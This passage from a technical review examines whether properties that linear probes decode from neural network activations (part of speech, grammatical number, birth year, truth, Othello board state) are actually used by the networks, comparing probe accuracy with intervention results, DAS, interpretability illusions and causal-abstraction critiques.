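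| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words correct before | Words correct after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
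| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Probes decode part of speech and phrase starts about equally accurately, but removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, while removing phrase-start information lowered it by 0.8. Restoring the part-of-speech labels fully recovered the lost accuracy, so the drop probably wasn't caused by losing other information.

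BERT also made the kind of errors we would expect from a network that had lost information about part of speech. Its accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. These errors are better evidence that BERT uses part of speech than a fall in accuracy alone, because they match the information it lost.

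Elazar and colleagues also tested grammatical relations, such as subject and object, but there the method removed the whole activation, and random removal did exactly as much harm. In a version of the experiment where BERT could see the word it had to predict, the rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance was 0.085, but six properties are far too few to rule out a relationship. The contrast between part of speech and phrase starts is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a correlation.

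BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing them between layers 5 and 7 harmed masked-word prediction more than removing them from the last layer, although the effect for phrase starts was small. The information in the last layer could therefore be left over from earlier use. Part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although a probe could read it accurately at the masked position only near the last layer.

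### How an accurate probe ends up pointing the wrong way

These experiments don't explain why a probe would find a direction the network doesn't use when a better one is available. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) offers an explanation for probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth, by ordinary least squares. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, usually to make the probe predict better on new data. Emneby and colleagues show that the penalty can also determine whether the probe finds a direction that the network uses.

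Start by shifting the activations and the target so that each averages zero. Then describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. Because of this, the fitting problem splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of activation j along one direction, fⱼ the target for that example, and n the number of examples. The weight w on this direction minimises

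Σ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution takes three steps:

1. At the minimum the slope is zero, so Σ zⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0.
2. Collecting the terms in w gives w(Σ zⱼ² + λ) = Σ zⱼfⱼ.
3. Dividing both sides by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

With no penalty, the weight is the covariance of the coordinate and the target (how much they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the coordinate (how much it varies). A direction along which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight.

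In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target will have a small covariance with it by chance. This covariance has a typical size of σ_v σ_f / √n, where n is the sample size and σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate along the direction and of the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a typical weight of σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

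Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the network uses one direction and ignores another, along which its activations vary much less.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Quiet and ignored | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the ignored direction more than four times the weight of the used one. This hardly affects its predictions, because a typical movement along the ignored direction is only 0.01 and changes the prediction by about 0.01, while a typical movement along the used direction changes it by 0.5. But the weight vector points mostly along the ignored direction, so if someone swaps the coordinate along this vector between two runs, the used coordinate moves only about 5% of the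 way to its new value. With the penalty, it moves almost all the way.

A probe can decode the right information and still be nearly useless for an intervention. The penalty fixes this by keeping the divisor from falling below λ/n. A direction that has no covariance with the probe's target still gets no weight, however much it varies, so the penalty doesn't simply favour high-variance directions.

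### Birth years in Llama and a ten-times-better probe

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", which the model completes with the digit for a decade. For 8,000 people, they recorded the layer 8 activation at the end of the name, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then replaced one person's coordinate along a given direction with that of another, the source person. For example, someone born in the 1920s might receive the coordinate of someone born in the 1980s. The *intervention loss* is the average squared difference, in decades, between the decade the model then predicts and the source person's actual decade.

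The experiment compared an unpenalised probe, a penalised probe and a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS), which directly optimises the result of the swaps.

| Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Penalised probe (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
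| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest error, but intervening with it did not reduce the loss, which stayed at 13.7. The penalised probe did nearly as well as DAS, though both were far from perfect. A loss of 6.4 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the unpenalised probe's directions, each useless alone, combine into something the model uses. They ran DAS on the space spanned by the 100 components with the largest weights and found no direction there that changed the output. These components held only about a third of the probe's squared weight, so the test isn't exhaustive.

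Testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem in Llama. When the data were split to check this, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, while the penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. So far this is ordinary overfitting, which good practice already guards against.

But that explanation doesn't work for the second network they tested, a four-layer toy transformer. Earlier researchers had trained it to predict symbols produced by a process that switches between three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks how probable each state is, given the symbols so far, and probes can read these probabilities from the network's activations almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues could list every sequence of up to eight symbols and fit probes on the complete set, with no sampling error.

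On a held-out split, the unpenalised probe had an error of 0.00043 and the penalised probe had an error of 0.0049, more than ten times as high. Yet steering along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions. When the probes were fitted to the complete set, the intervention loss was 0.214 for the unpenalised probe, 0.00195 for the penalised probe and 0.00188 for DAS. A single direction accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight, and its variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be only rounding error.

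This is the clearest example in the literature covered here of decodability differing from use. Probes are usually judged by their accuracy on new data, and the more accurate probe found directions that had no effect.

There is less evidence for Emneby and colleagues' positive advice, which is to try several penalties and keep the one with the lowest intervention loss. They used intervention results to choose the penalty, so it is unsurprising that the chosen probe did reasonably well. It is more informative that one of about a dozen candidates, each fitted only to predict the target, was within 30 degrees of the DAS direction. In Llama, too large a penalty made the interventions worse again. The study covers one large model, and its theory doesn't cover logistic probes, the most common kind.

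### A truth probe that the model partly uses

A probe direction can also mix components that the network uses with components that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Although the model was instructed to respond to factual statements with the wrong answer, "True" or "False", the probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

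Tiwari and colleagues split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe direction, and again by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, a small overlap but well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

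Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. But a comparison of sets of 16 features shows that high influence by itself wasn't enough.

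| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most influential by a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. Removing a feature that is rarely active changes little, even if it points in the same direction as the probe. The features in the most successful set were chosen partly by how active they were.

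*Much Easier Said Than Done* reports a similar result for individual units in four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. The units that a probe picked out were only weakly related to the units whose removal hurt the network's performance. A unit's selectivity and average activity together gave a better prediction of the damage from removing it.

Tiwari and colleagues' title is stronger than their result. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use this direction to some extent. When removing the shared features changed an answer, it usually changed "True" to "False" (86 cases in 800, with only 4 going the other way), which makes sense if these features carry evidence that a statement is true. A large probe weight on a feature does not show that the model relies on that feature. The experiment covers one model and one layer.

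### Decoded concepts that steering barely moves

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight language models 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

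Interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed evidence about whether the model uses the decoded information. Ding and Zhang used pairs of questions that differ only in the direction of cause and effect, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed between the two. Removing one activation direction, derived from such pairs, from layer 27 shrank that difference by 96.3%, while removing a random direction barely changed it. But pushing activations along the derived direction changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 points.

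Replacing the entire activation at layer 27 with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This is weaker evidence about the decoded direction because layer 27 is near the end of the model, so the replacement transfers almost everything that determines the answer.

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper and less after one that has become final. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. A direction computed from 756 pairs of prompts separated the two kinds of outcome, including on new prompts written by a different language model, but steering along it didn't reliably change how much the model chose to bet. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "final" or towards "paper".

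The null result is believable but supports only a limited conclusion. In tests without steering, the language models didn't reproduce the human pattern, so perhaps Gemma's bets don't depend on this distinction and the direction had nothing to control. The direction also had only a small effect when the researchers asked the model directly to classify the outcome. Pushing towards "final" raised the share of "final" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 12.0%.

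### Counting objects with information that is hard to read

The opposite mismatch is also possible, and Huang and Chang found both kinds in one network. Their image transformer counts from one to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid without mistakes. It has 12 layers, with an activation for each image patch and for one extra position, called CLS, which it uses to produce its answer.

The network answers 2 for an image with objects A and B, and 1 for an image with only A. In the middle layers, replacing A's activation in the one-object run with its activation from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. A is in the same place in both images, so the swaps should arguably have changed nothing if the activation described only A. By the middle layers, A's activation must therefore contain information about the rest of the image, and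 later layers must use it.

| Position | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches containing objects | Probe reads the count poorly; swapping changes the answer | Probe is over 90% accurate; swapping has no effect |
| CLS | Probe is over 90% accurate; swapping has no effect | Probe is over 90% accurate; swapping changes the answer |

The information must be in the activations, so "poorly decodable" means only that this linear probe has trouble reading it. One reason may be that the middle layers don't store the count itself. Huang and Chang removed two of the three objects from an image, then replaced the remaining rectangle's activation with its activation from the full image. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The rectangle's activation may encode something like "there is more elsewhere", which affects the count without specifying it.

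The probe may also have had too little data. Huang and Chang trained it on 750 of their 1,000 images, and a linear probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of that few images. More data might narrow the gap in the middle layers.

In the last layers, the count is easy to decode from the object patches, but the needed information has already reached CLS and the network doesn't read the patches again. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that swaps at CLS fail in the middle layers because attention is still writing new information there, which soon dilutes whatever a researcher inserts. They found the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images.

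### Grammatical number, where the probe led to the mechanism

Grammatical number is the best-studied case in which a probe found something the network uses. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes for number on a recurrent language model, then used them to adjust the model's activations as it read difficult sentences. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes the adjustment as sending the probe's error signal back into the model. The model's accuracy on verb agreement rose substantially. This improvement is hard to explain if the model ignored what the probes were reading, and, unlike a drop in accuracy, it can't be a side effect of general damage.

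Lasri and colleagues ran the corresponding removal experiment on BERT, with sentences like the one about the boy with the keys. Their probes had found one set of number directions in nouns and another in masked verbs. BERT became worse at choosing between "opens" and "open" when they removed the noun directions at the subject's position, and also when they removed the verb directions at the masked verb's position. The loss in accuracy closely followed how much number information the removal destroyed in later layers.

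As a control, they also swapped the two sets of directions. Removing the verb directions from the subject did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions from the gap, even though both sets came from accurate probes for the same concept in the same network. A researcher who had trained a probe on verbs and tested it at "boy" would have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use the subject's number there.

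The effect also depended on the layer. Removing number from the subject hurt performance only up to layer 8, and removing it from the gap hurt only after layer 9, even though a probe can already decode number at the gap almost perfectly in the middle layers. This is probably because attention can restore the erased information as long as the subject is still passing number on, which is similar to Huang and Chang's explanation for CLS.

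Much of the information about whether "boy" is singular or plural reaches the gap through other words in the sentence. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the gap from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but when they stopped every position from attending to it, accuracy fell by up to about 40. Some of the copies of this information that probes find at neighbouring words may therefore help carry it to the gap.

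Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found both used and unused information about number in Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. They studied smaller parts of the mechanism by training sparse autoencoders on the model. Removing "plural" features from a plural subject, as in "the men in the park", made the model produce "is" instead of "are", and inserting them had the opposite effect. But only some of the plural features on plural nouns affected the verb, and one of those did so only when other words separated the subject from the verb.

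Features for "singular" were less effective than those for "plural". Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and defaults to singular, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. A two-way probe could not have revealed this asymmetry, because its evidence for "plural" is by construction evidence against "singular", whichever of the two the network marks.

### The Othello board and the direction of truth

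In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the Othello network on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. The games were random sequences of legal moves, without any strategy. There are far too many possible games to memorise, and whether a move is legal depends on the position and colour of the discs. A network that predicts legal moves well should therefore need to keep track of the board, or of something equivalent.

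In "Emergent World Representations", Li et al. found that probes could decode the state of each square on an Othello board from the activations of a network trained to predict legal moves. They then altered the activations until a probe's output showed a different disc on a chosen square, and ran the rest of the network from there. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could produce, so the predictions were not just based on similar games from training.

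The original probes were nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used linear probes on the same network to decode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Pushing activations along these probes' directions was enough to change the predicted moves. In this case, the relabelling that had made linear probes more accurate also made interventions easier.

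In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used both probes and interventions to study how language models represent truth. Shifting activations along a truth direction made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They conclude that sufficiently large models compute the truth of simple statements and represent it linearly.

Their preferred direction, the difference in means between true and false statements, had more effect on the output than the direction of an ordinary logistic probe. Emneby and colleagues' formula may explain why. As the penalty λ grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label, which for a two-way label are proportional to the difference in means. The difference in means therefore behaves like a very heavily penalised probe and gives little influence to directions in which the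 activations vary little. The formula doesn't cover logistic probes, so the comparison is loose, but the two findings are consistent.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one reason why training a model to predict text would produce a truth direction that the model uses. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so knowing that a text has been unreliable so far helps to predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on such data. It quickly memorised individual facts and later began to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

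### What separates the two groups

Probe accuracy doesn't predict which cases succeed. On the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe was far more accurate than the probe that worked. The count was easiest to decode from object patches after the network had stopped using them.

Whether the task requires the concept is a better guide to whether the network uses it. BERT can't choose between "opens" and "open" without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and the Othello network can't find legal moves without some equivalent of the board, but the letter c didn't affect the answer in Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task. If a task requires a concept, the network must use it somewhere, but not necessarily in the direction that a probe finds. Llama needs some information about a person's birth year to name the right decade, yet the unpenalised probe still found a direction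 that had no effect.

An intervention also has to target the right position and layer to succeed. Those that worked acted before later layers had finished using the information, and at a point where attention would not replace it. The grammatical number encoded at "boy" meets this condition in BERT's early layers but not in its last ones, although a probe can decode it almost perfectly at every layer.

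Finally, the network's own activations must vary appreciably along the direction, and that variation must be related to the concept at that position. A penalty or a difference in means helps with this, but neither would have made it valid to apply a verb direction to a noun.

These conditions make it more likely that the network uses what a given probe decodes, but the published cases don't show how often this is true of ordinary probes. Researchers who wanted to show that a network uses a decodable concept chose concepts that the task plainly required, and several who wanted to show that a network can fail to use one designed their experiments to produce that result. A typical probe, such as one for deception in a large language model, falls between these cases because it is unclear which of the model's outputs depend on the concept, and at which layer.

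## What a successful or failed intervention shows

Changing an activation is a more direct test of use than training a probe on it, but either result can mislead. An intervention may fail because it missed a concept that the network uses, or succeed by changing the output through a mechanism that is not active in ordinary runs.

### Why an edit can fail although the network uses the concept

The edit may leave the concept in place. In the two-unit network, removing unit 2 leaves intact the copy of number in unit 1, which determines the verb. BERT may also contain such copies. Canby and colleagues used INLP to remove eight directions for the subject's number from BERT's last layer, then applied a separate nonlinear probe. If no trace of number remained, this probe should have assigned "singular" and "plural" a probability of 50% each. It still assigned the more probable answer about 83% on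 average.

Later layers may also compensate for the edit. In *self-repair*, a component that normally does little becomes active when an earlier one stops working. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found this in large language models, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a network's output is A + B, where A is normally 1 and B is computed as 1 − A. Normally B is 0, so the output comes entirely from A. If A is removed, B rises to 1 and the output stays the same, so A looks useless. Removing A while holding B at 0 would reduce the output to 0 and reveal A's contribution.

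Finally, the push may be too weak, which is the natural objection to a large study from September 2026.

### A disputable null result in Pythia

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At every size, a linear probe decoded the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000, the earliest point tested. Xun then scaled the probe direction to length 1, added it to the activation, and measured the change in the model's answer score. This score is the correct token's logit (the number the model converts into a probability) minus the highest logit of any other token.

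In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length. Of the other five effects, one was helpful and four were harmful, all four in the first 2,000 steps. Chance alone would put about two outside that range. Xun concludes that a probe can detect a concept very well and still be useless for changing the model's behavior.

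Xun reports that the typical size of the activations' component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training in the largest model. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at the first checkpoint, far beyond the model's usual range. At the last checkpoint, the same push was less than half the typical size and may have been too small to turn one answer into the other.

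Xun replies that the response stayed flat at every strength tested, so the null results don't come from using a single weak intervention. That would be a good answer if the strengths went well above 2, but the paper doesn't list them.

The measurements were also noisy. The largest effect of a length-1 push in the study was 0.016, which changes the odds between two tokens by less than 2%. The noise level was 0.029 for the second-largest model and 0.033 for the largest, so even the one helpful result, from the largest model, was below the noise level.

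Xun also argues that models respond less and less to the probe direction, because the push's effect divided by the typical component size stayed tiny as that size increased as much as 57-fold. But the push always had length 1, so this ratio would have shrunk even if the models' response to it had not changed.

By the end of training, the largest model's answer scores separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.909, so the model must have used some relevant information somewhere. The null result is modest evidence that it didn't use one particular direction at one layer. Swapping whole activations at the same place would have shown whether anything there could change the answer, but Xun deliberately tested only the simplest kind of edit.

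### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An intervention that changes the output can also mislead about which concept the network uses. In most English sentences, the subject and the noun nearest the verb have the same number, so a direction fitted to the subject's number may partly encode the nearest noun's number. If editing the activations along that direction switches the verb between singular and plural, the network may be using the number of the nearest noun.

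An edit can also produce activations that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that this happens across a wide range of methods. These activations are sometimes harmless, but they can also switch on pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs. The output then seems to confirm a hypothesis that is false for ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with a swap along a single direction. Their toy network copies its input x to the output through three hidden units:

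units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| What the swap changes | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
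| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works perfectly, although swapping either unit alone has no effect on the output. It takes the difference of 4 in unit 1 and adds half of it to each unit. This sets unit 2 to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run, and the output doubles that value. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap seems to locate a variable but creates a new pathway.

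In a transformer, many dimensions of an MLP's activation have no effect on anything later in the network. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then combines them linearly into 768, which discards at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and GPT-2 should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research found that some parts of the attention step signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later parts use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the signal inside this MLP and another in the layer's main output. They then swapped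 activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name.

| Swap | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole layer output | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the layer output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
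| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is measured in log odds, and a reduction above 100% reverses it on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that later weights ignore, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the layer output passes both checks. (Its "disconnected part" is the part that the three main name-copying components cannot read.)

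### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same test would reject good directions. They apply it to unit 3 of the toy network. The output depends only on how far the activation lies along (0, 2, 1), so removing unit 3's disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

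This figure depends on not rescaling the remainder to length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the problem worse. The units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the illusory direction also passes the test, because it leaves a remainder that points the same way. The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in a network where only one direction affects the output. This is a limitation of the toy network; GPT-2's MLP has hundreds of directions that affect the output.

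Wu and colleagues' more general point is better. Inputs make activations vary along many directions, which can include directions that later weights ignore. A direction the network uses can therefore have a large disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that, with rotated axes, their illusory direction plays the role of unit 3, but they argue that removing the illusion by rotation in GPT-2 would mean mixing the MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to have different functions.

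Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since DAS often scores far higher. But an intervention can reduce the preference for the right name without changing any answers, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues think such a reduction still matters, because three components that each have this effect could together flip the answer.

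Makelov and colleagues have the better case on whether the MLP direction shows use. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful swap there is little evidence of anything the MLP learned. Whether to call this an illusion or a fact about geometry matters less. The definition of use must also require that the edit work through values and pathways that occur in the network's ordinary runs.

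### How complete and selective edits to BERT are

Canby and colleagues measured how well several methods avoid leaving the concept in place or damaging another. Completeness, as before, is high if the edit fully changed the target property, and selectivity is high if it left other properties alone. For an edit that removes number, the target is an even 50% for "singular" and "plural", and

completeness = 1 − 2δ

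The factor of 2 is there because no answer can be further than 0.5 from an even split. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer at the intervention strength where its reliability is highest.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the opposite value, linear (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
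| Set the opposite value, nonlinear (three methods) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Remove number (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove number (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits generally changed the target concept more completely but also changed other concepts more. No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

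AlterRep and INLP used the same linear probes, so the directions don't explain the difference in their effects. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep in the last layer cut BERT's accuracy on verbs from 98.6% to nearly zero, so it flipped the number of almost every verb. Someone who had only removed the directions with INLP could have badly underestimated how much BERT relies on number.

Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a concept works poorly because the goal makes little sense. Changing an activation from singular to plural has a natural target, the activation for "the boys with the keys", but removing number has no such target because no English sentence has a subject without number.

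### Do these measures assume what they test?

Measuring completeness and selectivity with probes doesn't make the argument circular, because the validation probes only check what the edit did to the activation. The evidence for use comes from BERT's choice of verbs, which is measured without a probe. Canby and colleagues also chose the validation probes' training sentences so that the subject's number didn't predict the other noun's number. In the last layer, these probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

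So the reasoning isn't circular, but it can still fail if the probes miss a copy of the concept. In the two-unit network, a validation probe would read unit 2, like the original probe. Setting unit 2 to its opposite would therefore get a perfect completeness score of 1 but leave the verb unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use number at that layer. Training another probe on the edited activations would reveal the copy of number in unit 1.

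The validation probes were also not trained on edited activations. Some of the information about grammatical number that they seemed to detect after INLP may reflect errors on unfamiliar input, so the 83% figure is weaker evidence of surviving information than it looks. The selectivity score covered only one other property, whether the noun before the verb was singular or plural, so an edit could score well and still damage information about tense or word meaning.

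### Alignment maps that fit anything

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than checking whether the verb changes, because every swap must have the effect that a stated algorithm predicts. To compare the network with the algorithm, it uses an alignment map that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations, but the general definition allows any reversible map.

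Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the claim empty. If any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable list, as texts do.
2. No layer gives two inputs the same activation.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
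4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The map can act as a giant lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, run the algorithm on it, and write the results into the coordinates that researchers swap. After a swap, the reverse map picks an activation that makes the network give the required output. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, much as an ideal probe could itself work out a sentence's grammar.

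This also happens in practice, even without the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues tried to align Pythia models with an algorithm that first determines which name is repeated, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. A flexible map reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

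Restricting the map to rotations makes a successful intervention much more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this restriction. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, however, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

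*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesised variable. A map slightly more flexible than a rotation could make the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task.

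A better restriction is to choose a simple map in advance and require it to work on data it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names absent from its training data, interchange accuracy was low. This test rules out lookup tables, but a map that has found a variable the network uses should pass it. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how simple the map must be and recommend deciding case by case.

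### Tests that would justify the claim

Random directions are a common control for interventions, but a direction can have a larger effect than a random one for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to represent. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. The sentence strongly influenced the answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models' later explanations also drew on it. In one model, a direction for the endorsed option had a larger effect on the explanation than a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect with edits of similar size, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed.

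To justify saying that BERT uses the subject's number at the gap in a given layer, a researcher would need several results together:

1. Setting number to its opposite changes "opens" to "open" and "open" to "opens", while the choice between "open" and "close" stays much the same.
2. Swapping in an activation from another sentence with the same number leaves the verb's number unchanged.
3. Separate probes confirm that the edit changed the subject's number and left other properties alone, and the edited activations stay within the range of ordinary runs.
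4. The effect clearly exceeds that of a direction fitted to scrambled labels, with the actual size of both edits reported.
5. Swapping the whole activation at that place has a similar effect, which guards against the subspace illusion.
6. The direction still works with new nouns and sentence structures, and the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

If removing grammatical number also makes BERT's verb agreement worse, BERT depends on the information there. If it doesn't, BERT may have compensated for the edit (self-repair) or used remaining copies of the information, so the other results may still be correct. Eftekharizadeh likewise argues that a failed test shows only that the network's use of the concept through the tested pathway is "not established". A null result is informative about a particular place in the network when the edit demonstrably changed the concept, was large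 enough, and left no copies of it.

The evidence that BERT uses grammatical number meets much of this standard. AlterRep flips nearly all the verbs between singular and plural. Lasri and colleagues found that removing number directions at a position hurt performance only when the directions belonged to that position, which general damage would not explain. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 leaves some doubt about how much of its effect comes from number alone.

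## Representation as information that is used and can be wrong

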